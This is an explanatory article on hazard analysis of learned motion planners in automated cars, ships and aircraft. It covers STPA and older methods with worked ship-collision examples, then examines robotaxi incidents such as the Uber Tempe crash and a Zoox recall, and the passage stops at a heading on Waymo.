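# Hazard analysis of learned motion planners: how wrong speed, heading and other setpoints arise and how safety is assured

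## What a motion planner passes to the controllers below it

A motion planner is the component of an automated vehicle that chooses its path, speed or manoeuvre for the next few seconds. It sends target values, called setpoints, to lower-level controllers, which adjust the steering, brakes, rudder or engines until the vehicle matches them. Cars, ships, aircraft and drones all have some version of this arrangement. For decades engineers wrote planners by hand, as rules and scoring formulas that a colleague could read and dispute. Many newer planners are neural networks trained on recorded driving or in simulation, so nobody has written down the rule that produces a particular speed or heading.

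Hazard analysis identifies how a system could cause harm, ideally before it does. It was developed for machines whose accidents mostly began with something breaking. A learned planner doesn't fit this pattern well, because it can send a dangerous setpoint while every part of the vehicle works as designed.

### One decision, from camera to brake and back

Suppose a car is driving down a city street and another car is standing still ahead in its lane. Cameras and other sensors supply images and distances. Perception software turns these into a list of objects with positions and a map of the road that is free to drive on. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, which for a standing car is usually where it is now. The planner uses this information, together with the route and the car's own speed, to pick a trajectory that either stops behind the standing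 car or goes round it. A tracking controller compares that trajectory with the car's measured motion many times a second and sends steering, throttle and brake commands to reduce the difference. Actuators carry out the commands, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle starts again.

The engineering body SAE International divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational work. In *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, Yang, Di and colleagues use that division to build a control hierarchy for a highway pilot, a system that drives on motorways while a person stays ready to take over. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality".) The strategic controller sets the goal of the trip and can call it off. The tactical controller, which contains the motion planner, generates the trajectory. The operational controller follows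 that trajectory as closely as it can and is not responsible for judging whether it is safe. Yang and colleagues consider the tactical level the most critical for this system's safety.

Limiting the controller to tracking makes it easier to verify, since engineers can test how closely it follows a path without considering the surrounding traffic. But in this design, nothing below the planner will stop the vehicle if the planned trajectory leads into a parked lorry.

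Engineers draw such a hierarchy with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control, gives each controller two parts: a control algorithm, which picks the command, and a process model, which holds the controller's information about the thing it controls and its surroundings. For a car's planner, the process model is the list of objects, their forecast movements and the car's own speed. A sound algorithm can still produce a bad command if the process model is wrong. This could happen if, for instance, an aircraft's flight control system orders the elevator (the hinged surface that pitches the nose) to move and then records the movement as done without measuring it. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a downward arrow means only that the designers have provided a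 way to send the command, which may arrive late, never arrive or not be obeyed.

### The setpoint in a car, a ship and an aircraft

A car planner's output can be very compact. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, ran seventeen planners, one learned and sixteen hand-written, in a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed real drives. Each planner sent the same controller six waypoints at half-second intervals, covering three seconds of driving. The spacing between waypoints determines the speed, so no separate speed value is sent. At a steady 50 km/h the points are 6.9 m apart. To stop the car at 7 m/s², which is hard braking, the gaps have to shrink to roughly 6.1, 4.3, 2.6 and 0.8 m, after which the remaining points coincide. A planner that places the points slightly too far apart therefore commands too high a speed.

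A ship's planner typically sends a heading and a speed. The autopilot compares the compass reading with the ordered heading and sets the rudder angle, while the engine control holds the propeller's revolutions. Heading is the direction the bow points. Wind or current can push the hull sideways, so the ship may drift towards a shoal even while the autopilot holds exactly 090 degrees. Large ships also respond slowly, so a heading change that comes too late may leave no room for a second one.

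An aircraft's setpoints are often an attitude (pitch and roll angles) and a speed for the engines to hold. Teaching slides about a landing accident (Thomas, 2020) show a control loop in which a human pilot is the controller and the commands include pitch, roll and throttle. The dangerous command in that example is an ordinary pitch-up, given while airspeed is low. The pilot believes that thrust is rising, or will rise, to match. If it does not, the aircraft loses more speed as the nose comes up and may become uncontrollable. Software could send the same command on the same mistaken assumption.

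### How a planner is learned

Imitation and reinforcement learning differ in where the training signal comes from. End-to-end training refers to how much of the chain from sensor to setpoint the training covers, so a planner can be both imitative and end-to-end, as many are.

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. Developers record what human drivers did, then adjust the network until its output is close to the human's in the same situation. If the driver's car passed through points p₁ to p₆ and the network proposes q₁ to q₆, training might reduce the average distance between them, (1/6) Σ |qₖ − pₖ|. That formula has no term for what lies beside the road. A waypoint half a metre too far left raises the average by the same amount whether a grass verge or a lorry is on that side. Many developers therefore add a penalty for collisions.

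Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that imitation learns a good deal from modest amounts of data and saves developers from having to write a reward. But demonstrations are expensive and sometimes poor, and recordings contain few of the rare events that matter most. Imitation is also prone to covariate shift, in which a car that strays slightly from the human's line enters situations that the recordings never contained, and its errors there tend to compound.

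In reinforcement learning, the planner learns from rewards instead of recorded human driving. It drives, usually in simulation, and receives rewards for progress and penalties for events such as collisions. Training makes the choices that led to higher total rewards more likely. Developers specify the driving behavior only indirectly, through the reward.

Developers turned to end-to-end training because they were dissatisfied with the modular pipeline, in which separate teams build perception, prediction and planning, and errors accumulate from one module to the next. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to improve the final driving. According to *DriveSafer* (2026), early end-to-end systems produced steering and pedal commands directly from sensor data, while recent ones produce local motion plans. The change matters for safety work because an engineer can check a trajectory against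 the road edge and the positions of other cars before a tracking controller acts on it. An end-to-end system can still have recognisable modules. UniAD, the learned system in Look's comparison, has modules for tracking, mapping and forecasting, which developers train together to improve the plan.

In end-to-end driving, imitation remains the dominant source of supervision and trajectories have become the dominant output, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that searched the literature up to June 2026 and kept 114 papers and other resources. The survey gives no percentages, but by a rough count, nine of the twenty representative methods and benchmarks in its table list behaviour cloning or imitation as the training signal. Nine is probably an undercount, because UniAD's planner also learns from human driving logs, though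 the table lists UniAD under multi-task supervision. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent end-to-end approaches, but reinforcement learning appears in only one entry of the survey's table, alongside imitation, for a benchmark's assorted agents.

Reinforcement learning may be rare, but it can still perform well. In results that Look compiled for the nuPlan planning benchmark, the reinforcement-learning planner CaRL scored 91.3 on one test set, 1.5 points behind a strong rule-based planner. Guan and colleagues counted only published research and left out company systems whose makers disclose too little to compare, so their count may be a poor guide to the robotaxis now on the road.

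According to the survey, most public papers report empirical improvements, such as better benchmark scores or an added emergency-braking module, and formal verification of large end-to-end planners is much less developed. A benchmark score is an average over the scenarios its makers included, so it does not prove that the setpoints stay within stated limits for every input in a stated range, as a formal guarantee would. Guan and colleagues expect practical systems to need something outside the learned planner to check its proposals, such as a safety filter, which alters a command that would break a limit.

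### Loss, hazard and failure

Checking a proposal requires some account of what makes it dangerous. Safety engineers use the words "loss" and "hazard" for this, and define them more strictly than most people do. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a wrecked hull. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. "The vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard. Drivers who follow too closely usually get home unharmed, but they are in a hazardous state the whole way because the car in front might brake. Leveson and Thomas class "brake failure" as a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. They advise analysts not to mention components when wording hazards, because naming one cause early makes the others easier to miss.

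Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a failure as the inability of a component (or a system) to perform its intended function, meaning what its specification requires. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they worked as designed.

A setpoint is a target value, and whether it leads to a hazard depends on where and when the planner sends it. According to the Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads*, an average family car travelling at 50 km/h needs 35 m to stop on a dry road and 41 m on a wet one. In both cases the car travels 21 m while the driver reacts, and braking then takes 14 m on the dry road and 20 m on the wet one. If a stationary car comes into view 38 m ahead, the approaching car stops 3 m short of it on the dry road. On the wet road it has only 17 m left for braking, so, assuming constant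 deceleration, it hits the stationary car at about 19 km/h. With a setpoint of 40 km/h, it would have stopped in 30 m on the wet road. But on a motorway where everyone else is driving at 110 km/h, a setpoint of 50 km/h may be dangerous because it is too slow.

These figures assume a human driver. The Queensland Government's *How long it takes to stop driving an average family car* allows 1.5 seconds for reaction and a deceleration of about 7 m/s² in the dry. Stopping distance is v·t + v²/2a, where v is speed, t is reaction time and a is deceleration, so a computer that reacts in half a second needs about 21 m in the dry and 27 m in the wet. It can stop before an obstacle 24 m away on a dry road but not on a wet one, and the same is true of a human driver at 38 m.

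Older methods of hazard analysis would go through this car part by part, ask how each part might break, and trace the consequences. This finds hazards such as a burst brake hose, but it would miss the one on the wet road, where no part broke. The planner sent a valid speed within the legal limit, the tracking controller held it, and the brakes performed to specification. An analyst could add "planner sends excessive speed" to the list of failures, but whether a speed is excessive depends on the road surface, the distance to the obstacle and how far the sensors can see, so the entry would have to describe a situation rather than a broken part.

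It is also harder to say when a learned planner has failed. A failure is a departure from a requirement, and *Engineering a Safer World* points out that where no requirement has been specified or assumed, "there can be no failure as any behavior is acceptable". Developers can and do set external requirements for a learned planner, such as staying on the road, but they have no written rule for each speed in each context. There is therefore often no rule that a particular setpoint of 50 km/h could violate.

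The problem predates machine learning. Leveson's standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors on its legs signalled touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals, which the software requirements did not mention. The software treated these signals as a landing and cut the engines about 40 m above the surface. The software met its requirements, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

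In one of Look's simulations, a car stands still 20 m ahead and UniAD's perception detects it. UniAD's learned planner still sends waypoints that run into the car, and the controller follows them, causing a collision after four seconds. Given the same perception output, the best hand-written planner passes the car on the left. Across all scenarios, UniAD's planner hit another car in 182 runs. In 31 of those, the hand-written planner completed the route, so Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. The other 151 are harder to assign because the hand-written planner did not complete the route either.

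## How analysts find dangerous setpoints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, focuses on commands rather than broken parts. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent and which hazards lead to them. Next, they draw a diagram of what controls what. They then list the commands that would be dangerous and the circumstances that make each one dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons the system might send such a command or fail to carry out a safe one.

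### Two ships on crossing courses

A ship is heading north at 12 knots (12 nautical miles per hour). Another ship, 3 nautical miles east and 3 north of it, is heading west at the same speed. Each is 3 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so they will collide there in 15 minutes if neither changes course or speed. A planner on the first ship sends headings and speeds to the autopilot and the engine control.

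If the planner orders a turn of 5° to starboard (right) and the ship turns instantly, the two ships miss by 0.19 miles. A 40° turn makes them miss by 1.45 miles, but only by 0.48 miles if it is made 10 minutes later. These figures come from the formula for ships of equal speed on a collision course, which gives the miss distance as D·sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle of the turn and D is the distance between the ships when it begins. Seen from the first ship, the other approaches in a straight line directly towards it, and a turn of θ rotates that line by θ/2. D is 4.24 miles at the start and 1.41 miles after 10 minutes, so waiting reduces the miss distance by two thirds. Real ships pass closer than these figures because their inertia delays the turn, as Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) point out in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*.

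A 40° turn to port (left) also gives 1.45 miles, but it takes the ship across the other's path, about 1.6 miles in front of its bow, while the turn to starboard takes it round the stern. Under Rule 15 of the international collision regulations, which Knowledge of Sea's *COLREG in easy language (Rule 15 & 16)* (2019) reproduces, a ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. The port turn can also fail if the other ship doesn't hold its course as it is supposed to. If its crew panic and turn 40° to starboard at the same moment, the two turns cancel out and the ships are on a collision course again, though closing at only about 2 knots.

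### Losses, hazards and who controls what

The losses here would include deaths, injuries and damage to either ship. The hazards need to be definite enough to check. Suppose the analyst writes two:

- H-1: The ship comes within 1 nautical mile of another vessel.
- H-2: The ship enters water too shallow for its hull.

Leveson and Thomas advise keeping this list of hazards to about seven to ten entries, because longer lists are hard to review. Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, such as "the ship must stay at least 1 mile from other vessels". The handbook also recommends constraints for when a hazard has arisen. For example, if another vessel comes within a mile, the ship must detect this and act to prevent a collision.

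Much of the later analysis depends on the choice of a 1-mile limit. In two simulated encounters, Patil and colleagues' planner passed other ships at 552 and 597 metres, or about 0.3 nautical miles. The researchers count both passes as safe, but an analyst using the 1-mile limit would count them as hazards.

The analyst next draws the diagram, which Leveson and Thomas call a control structure. At the top for this ship is a watch officer or remote operator, who sets the route and can overrule the planner. Below the planner are the autopilot and the engine control, then the rudder and the propeller. The handbook suggests using each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The planner is responsible for keeping out of the other ship's way, so its process model must contain that ship's position, course and speed, and a source such as radar must keep them up to date. It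 is also responsible for staying in deep water, which requires charted depths and the ship's own draught. If the designers have connected the radar but not the chart, the planner cannot prevent H-2, and the analyst can see this before anyone has written the software.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The handbook gives four ways for this to happen:

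1. The controller does not give the command when the situation needs it.
2. The controller gives the command, and giving it leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long. (This applies only to commands that have a duration.)

A wrong value belongs in category 2, which Leveson and Thomas divide into commands that may never be safe in the context, commands that are insufficient or excessive, and commands in the wrong direction. These subdivisions matter a great deal for a planner. It sends a heading and a speed constantly, so the danger is usually a wrong value rather than a missing command.

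Each entry lists the controller, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard. An entry for this ship might be "The planner orders a 5° turn to starboard while a ship 4.2 miles away is on a collision course [H-1]." The context has to describe the true situation. "The planner orders a small turn because it has the other ship's course wrong" includes a cause, which belongs in step four. "The planner orders a turn that results in a collision" gives an outcome without specifying when the order is dangerous.

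The turn to port matches neither hazard listed so far, because the ships pass more than a mile apart in deep water. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe command with no matching hazard as a sign that the hazard list is incomplete. So the analyst adds H-3: The ship crosses ahead of a vessel it must keep clear of.

The table below covers the ship's heading and speed commands. It assumes that the ship changes heading and speed instantly, that another ship holds its course and speed, and that a shoal lies 2 miles east of the first ship's original track.

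| Type | Unsafe command while the ships are on a collision course | Result | Constraint on the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | No change of heading or speed | Collision in 15 minutes [H-1] | Must order a change that gives a miss distance of at least 1 mile |
| Given, too little | 5° turn to starboard at the start | Miss by 0.19 miles [H-1] | Must turn at least 28° if it turns at once and keeps its speed |
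| Given, wrong direction | 40° turn to port at the start | Miss by 1.45 miles, crossing ahead [H-3] | Must not turn to port across the other ship's bow |
| Given, too little | Slow to 10 knots at the start | Miss by 0.38 miles [H-1] | Must slow to 7.3 knots or less if it keeps its heading |
| Given, wrong direction | Speed up to 18 knots at the start | Miss by 0.83 miles, crossing ahead [H-1, H-3] | Must not speed up to pass ahead |
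| Too late | 40° turn to starboard after 10 minutes | Miss by 0.48 miles [H-1] | Must order a 40° turn within 4.6 minutes |
| Stopped too soon | 40° turn to starboard, then back to north after 2 minutes | Miss by 0.25 miles [H-1] | Must hold the new heading for a little over 8 minutes |
| Lasts too long | 40° turn to starboard, never reversed | Reaches the shoal after about 15.5 minutes [H-2] | Must turn back before the shoal |

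The numbers in the last column apply only to this encounter. An engineer would write a general rule that the planner must not send a heading and speed with a predicted miss distance under 1 mile, and have the software calculate the limits for each encounter.

Analysts who examine commands one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Slowing to 7 knots gives a miss distance of 1.08 miles, and turning 40° to port gives 1.45 miles, so each alone satisfies H-1. Together they give 0.70 miles, because the ship is trying to pass ahead of the other ship and slowing down lets the other ship catch up. STPA can cover this combination, since a command's context may include earlier commands, but only if the analyst thinks to write "while the ship is turning to port".

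Some analysts alter the four categories. *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, by Zhong, Fang and other engineers at the Chinese carmaker BYD (2026), makes wrong strength a separate category so that analysts don't overlook it. The paper's steering example also treats "too late" as the same as "not given". Doing this in the crossing-ships example would lose useful information, because a 40° turn is safe after 4 minutes but not after 10, and a planner that never turns needs a different repair from one that takes too long to decide.

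Analysts following the handbook can't remove an entry just because a safeguard exists. The watch officer may notice the 5° turn and correct it, but may also be busy or react too late. Leveson and Thomas argue that designers would want the planner not to send the command, whether or not the officer could correct it.

### Why the planner might send the command

In the fourth step the analyst works backwards from an unsafe control action to its causes, which Leveson and Thomas call loss scenarios. They give four general reasons why a controller might send a bad command: its hardware fails, its algorithm is flawed, another controller sends it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong.

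The planner might choose the 5° turn because its algorithm puts too much weight on staying close to the planned route. In a learned planner, that flaw might lie in the training data or the reward rather than the code. The algorithm might also be sound but the process model wrong. For example, if the other ship has just turned from 293° to 270° but the tracking software still has the old course, the planner would calculate a miss distance of 1.03 miles for a 5° turn and accept it, when the true distance would be 0.19 miles.

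A scenario isn't finished until the analyst has explained where the wrong information came from. In the handbook's main example, an automatic brake controller on an aircraft does not brake after landing. It treats the aircraft as stopped because the wheel speed signal can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working. A better sensor would not help, because the sensor measures wheel speed correctly and the error is in taking locked wheels to mean that the aircraft has stopped.

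Analysts also have to consider safe commands that the ship does not carry out. For example, the planner might command 40° to starboard, but the message gets lost, the rudder responds slowly, or a remote operator sends a different heading at the same moment. *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship* (Park and Kim, 2025) includes a conflict of this kind, in which a remote centre sends contradictory orders and the ship alternates between two course corrections.

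Zhong and colleagues count failed execution as an unsafe control action, including a case where the steering moves in the reverse direction. Leveson and Thomas leave it to the fourth step because the command itself was fine. The distinction is useful because retraining the planner might fix the 5° turn but would not fix a jammed rudder.

### The older methods on the same ship

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, also uses guide words. The team takes an intended action, such as "turn 40° to starboard", and combines it with words like *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *early* and *late*. "Less" leads to the 5° turn, "reverse" to the turn to port and "late" to the 10-minute delay, so a HAZOP would produce most of the table above. But the team looks for departures from what the designers intended. If the designers intended the ship to hold its new heading for 20 minutes and never thought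 about the shoal, the ship would run aground while doing what they intended. For a learned planner, there may be no written intention for a given encounter.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part, so it would miss the wet-road crash. The team scores each failure, such as a jammed rudder, for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number, which helps the team decide what to fix first. A strict FMEA would also miss the 5° turn. Software versions of FMEA avoid this by counting wrong outputs as failures, which brings them closer to STPA.

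A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For the ship, the top event might be "passes within 1 mile", which requires both that the planner orders too small a turn and that the other ship fails to compensate. Analysts can use the tree to estimate how often the top event occurs. If (to invent some numbers) the planner errs in one crossing in 1,000 and the other ship fails to compensate one time in 10, the combination occurs once in 10,000 crossings. That holds only if the two events are independent. If the planner's errors all occur in fog, and the other ship fails to compensate half the time in fog, the combination occurs once in 2,000 crossings, five times as often.

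Carmakers also use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), a procedure from ISO 26262, the industry's standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. They rate a hazard in a specific driving situation for severity (up to S3), exposure, meaning how common the situation is (up to E4), and controllability, meaning how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (up to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D bringing the strictest requirements. The standard's table gives the same result as adding the three numbers, with a total of 10 giving D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A.

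Zhong and colleagues consider an automated driving system that fails to command any steering on a bend. On a highway with a concrete barrier, they rate this S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. On a city street at night with pedestrians nearby, controllability worsens to C2 and the level rises to ASIL C. Both ratings assume that somebody in the car can step in. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) gave every hazardous event C3 in *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, which analyses a car that never expects its occupant to take over. With that rating, the highway and city cases would both become ASIL D.

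HARA provides a way to rank hazards, which STPA lacks, but its ratings are also judgements. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues rate exposure to highway driving as E3, while Zhong and colleagues rate exposure to driving round a highway bend as E4, even though the second is part of the first and can hardly be more common. For a hazard of severity S3 in a driverless car, that one-point difference raises the rating from ASIL C to ASIL D.

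The standard's focus on malfunctions matters even more for planners. Zhong and colleagues assign no ASIL when a human driver steers too briefly, because no electronics malfunctioned, and refer the case to the analysis of intended functionality (SOTIF). A planner that orders a dangerous 5° turn while working as designed would also fall outside the standard's focus, because nothing has malfunctioned.

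### What the published studies found

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. Leveson invented STPA, so the claim needs independent support.

Zhong and colleagues report that STPA identified 67.7% more causal factors than FMEA in one case and 42.1% more than a fault tree in another. They don't publish the full lists of factors, so readers can't tell how many of the extra ones were important or how many overlapped. Part of the difference also arises because their version of STPA includes guide words for hacking, which they say FMEA and fault trees do not address. An FMEA team with the same prompts might have found more factors.

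In a closer comparison, *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied both methods to the obstacle-detection software of an autonomous ship. This software supplies the planner's process model, so an error in it can lead the planner to set a wrong heading. FMEA produced seven failure modes. Misclassifying an obstacle had the highest risk priority number (24), followed by gaps in coverage (18) and missed obstacles (16). STPA produced seven unsafe control actions and 21 loss scenarios.

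The two sets of results overlapped heavily, with four of the failure modes matching five of the unsafe control actions. Two unsafe control actions had no counterpart in the FMEA: sending incomplete information about an obstacle, and continuing to send information without updating it. An FMEA organised by what the software gets wrong could easily miss the second, since an old position was correct when the software computed it. Three failure modes (an unstable algorithm, poor performance in bad conditions and gaps in coverage) had no counterpart among the unsafe control actions. These are closer to causes than to commands, so a more detailed fourth step of the STPA might have found them. The scenarios from that step were rather general, with exactly three for each unsafe control action, and they mostly put the fault in the incoming data, the algorithm or the output. On this evidence, the two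 methods work better together, and the claim that STPA finds everything looks too strong.

Another weakness is that the FMEA severity scores are inconsistent. According to the researchers' table, three of the failure modes let an obstacle enter the ship's safety zone unnoticed, but their severity scores are 4, 3 and 2. If the slow-processing failure had received a 4, like the missed obstacle, its risk priority number would have doubled from 12 to 24 and tied for the highest.

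A master's thesis, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Applied to the Operation of Fully Autonomous Vessels*, reaches a similar conclusion about combining the methods. It compares STPA with a functional FMEA and a control HAZOP of a ship's guidance controller, the component that corresponds to a planner. The HAZOP-style guide words revealed further unsafe control actions in the communication between components. The thesis recommends borrowing from the older methods to improve STPA.

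The best-known car study in this area is by Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, who worked with the supplier Continental on a fully automated vehicle. They listed 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. The command they examined was a trajectory, which in their system is a series of points in time, each with a position, speed, acceleration, direction and several measures of how sharply these change. One unsafe control action is, in essence, that the driving platform does not provide a valid trajectory while the car is going too fast on a highway. In one scenario behind it, the platform receives wrong signals from a remote server because communication has broken down.

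In this example, the resulting constraint requires the platform to always provide a valid trajectory on a highway but doesn't define "valid". Each point on the trajectory has several values, and any of them could be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. For the crossing ships, the equivalent constraint would be "the planner must provide a valid heading", which a 5° turn might satisfy.

Park and Kim studied an autonomous ship with some of its systems working outside their design limits. Through expert workshops, they identified 10 hazards, 31 unsafe control actions and 92 loss scenarios. Several of these directly concern setpoints. For example, the ship might receive a full-throttle command before it has finished a turn, react too late to an approaching vessel after its sensors recover, or change course needlessly when the weather shifts slightly.

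The counts of 92 and 129 scenarios aren't directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. For Leveson and Thomas, a loss scenario explains what led to the unsafe command, but many of Park and Kim's scenarios describe what happens afterwards. For example, when the unsafe control action is that the ship doesn't start its backup propulsion, the scenarios describe it drifting into busy traffic or towards shallow water. Those consequences are worth knowing, but they don't explain why the backup stayed off.

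### Criticisms of STPA

These differences support the most common complaint about STPA, that the results depend on who does the analysis. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues listed 176 hazards where the handbook recommends at most ten, and some include causes, such as losing steering control because of a wrong torque signal. Park and Kim's hazards include "failure of sensors", a component failure of the kind that Leveson and Thomas exclude at this stage. *Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, 2025) analyses a ship's navigation system in the winter ice of the Baltic. The first unsafe control action it lists is that the system fails to request a sensor scan, without saying when the scan is needed. All these researchers had the handbook or Leveson's earlier work to follow.

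Defenders can answer that the method tolerates some mistakes. Every entry must trace back to a hazard and a loss, which lets a reviewer find gaps, and the steps overlap. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an analyst who wrongly labels a command as feedback. The analyst will miss the danger in step three but should find it in step four, which covers missing and delayed feedback. To rely less on one group's brainstorming, the thesis on autonomous vessels proposes searching for causes under fixed headings that cover communication, people, digital hardware and software, and mechanical parts. Measures like these probably make the results more consistent. Two teams could test this directly by analysing the same ship separately and comparing their tables.

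Critics also point out that STPA gives no probabilities. The Continental project identified 129 scenarios, but STPA provided no way to tell which were likely. Leveson and Thomas reply that a probability of failure makes sense for parts that wear out at random, but software and people don't behave that way. They also distrust the probabilities that engineers calculate. The maker of one type of aircraft battery calculated that cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

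The reply is persuasive about made-up failure rates for software, but less so about planners as a whole. A planner that always gives the same answer to the same input still meets traffic and weather that vary from day to day. It therefore has some real rate of ordering too small a turn in a particular strait, and an operator with limited time would want to know that rate. Zhong and colleagues give each unsafe control action a HARA rating before they look for its causes, for this reason. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* feeds the results of both methods into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each depends on the events that lead to it. Loss scenarios lead to unsafe control actions, then to hazards and then to losses. Somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and there may be little data for a new kind of ship.

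The most serious objection for a planner is that the analysis can miss contexts in which a command is unsafe. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories as "provably complete", which is reasonable for the categories themselves. Either a needed command is missing or a command is given, and a given command can be unsafe only because of the command itself, its timing or its duration. But the proof doesn't cover the contexts. The last row of the ship table exists only because somebody thought of a shoal. If ten features of an encounter matter, such as visibility, depth and the other ship's speed, and each can take five values, there are almost 10 million combinations, too many for a workshop to go through. The thesis on autonomous vessels acknowledges that a team will inevitably omit some cases and that a person working alone will omit more.

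An STPA table with no remaining unsafe entries shows only that the designers have dealt with every danger the analysts wrote down. HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees have the same limitation, so it is no reason to prefer them to STPA.

The analysis also depends on the quality of the control structure. According to Park and Kim, several early studies of autonomous ships left it out because too little was known about the designs. Farokhi and colleagues say that it is hard to build for new systems and that STPA can be slow, whereas the handbook claims the method has a low cost. Their solution is to reuse diagrams that system engineers have already made, especially ones that show messages in the order they occur. A late or out-of-order command is easier to notice in these than in a static diagram.

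Accidents are another source of missing contexts. Leveson and Thomas pair STPA with Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), in which analysts start from an accident and look for everything that contributed to it. They can then add any context they find to the next STPA table.

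## How wrong setpoints have arisen on the road

Robotaxi recall reports are a public source of contexts that an STPA workshop might miss. A company in the United States must send a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when it decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the recall usually means a software update. The companies write the reports, which are only a few pages long, but in several they explain how the software came to choose a dangerous speed or path. They don't use STPA, so where each case belongs in the control loop is a matter of interpretation. They also don't say whether the faulty part was learned from data or written by hand.

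Four kinds of fault in the control loop can cause a dangerous speed or path: a false process model, a wrong priority between goals (a flaw in the control algorithm), missing or late feedback, and a correct command that the car does not carry out. Missing feedback causes harm mainly by making the process model false, so a single incident can fall into more than one category.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and published its findings in 2019.

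The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph. Over the next few seconds the software switched its label for her several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, which it predicted would stay still or travel along the next lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

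The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres so that false alarms would not make the car brake hard. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, because Uber's design did not use maximum braking if a collision was already unavoidable.

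A car at 44 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 38 m to stop, which it covers in just under two seconds at its initial speed. For more than three seconds after the first detection, a correct forecast could have allowed the car to stop before hitting Herzberg. When the delay began, the car probably could no longer have stopped in time, but braking at once would have reduced the impact speed. In STPA terms, the braking command came too late, mainly because of a false process model and partly because of the delay, which Uber had chosen.

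The NTSB, however, concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. In April 2024 a test car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind, according to a chronology in NHTSA's recall files. The car's speed setpoint was too low for the context.

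### A confident forecast that was wrong

A year later, Zoox reported a purer case of a false process model. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (NHTSA, 2025) covers 270 vehicles and describes a situation in which another car moves slowly out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the software could make what Zoox calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other car would keep moving. The planner might then choose a path based on that prediction, leaving the robotaxi unable to respond in time when the other car stopped.

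A driver who sees a car creeping out of a driveway doesn't know whether it will pull out or wait, and will usually slow down enough to cope with either. If the prediction software is confident, giving almost all the probability to one outcome, the planner is unlikely to leave room for the other. The planner's choice may be sensible given the forecast, so testing it with accurate forecasts would not reveal the danger.

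Zoox found through simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph and resumed driverless service on slower roads two days after the crash. Zoox does not give a reason for the threshold, but stopping distance may explain it. With the reaction time and braking used in the Tempe calculation, a car needs about 32 m to stop from 40 mph and less than 15 m from 25 mph, so at the lower speed it has a better chance of stopping after the forecast proves wrong. Zoox had updated all its vehicles on public roads by 17 April.

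### Waymo and the school buses

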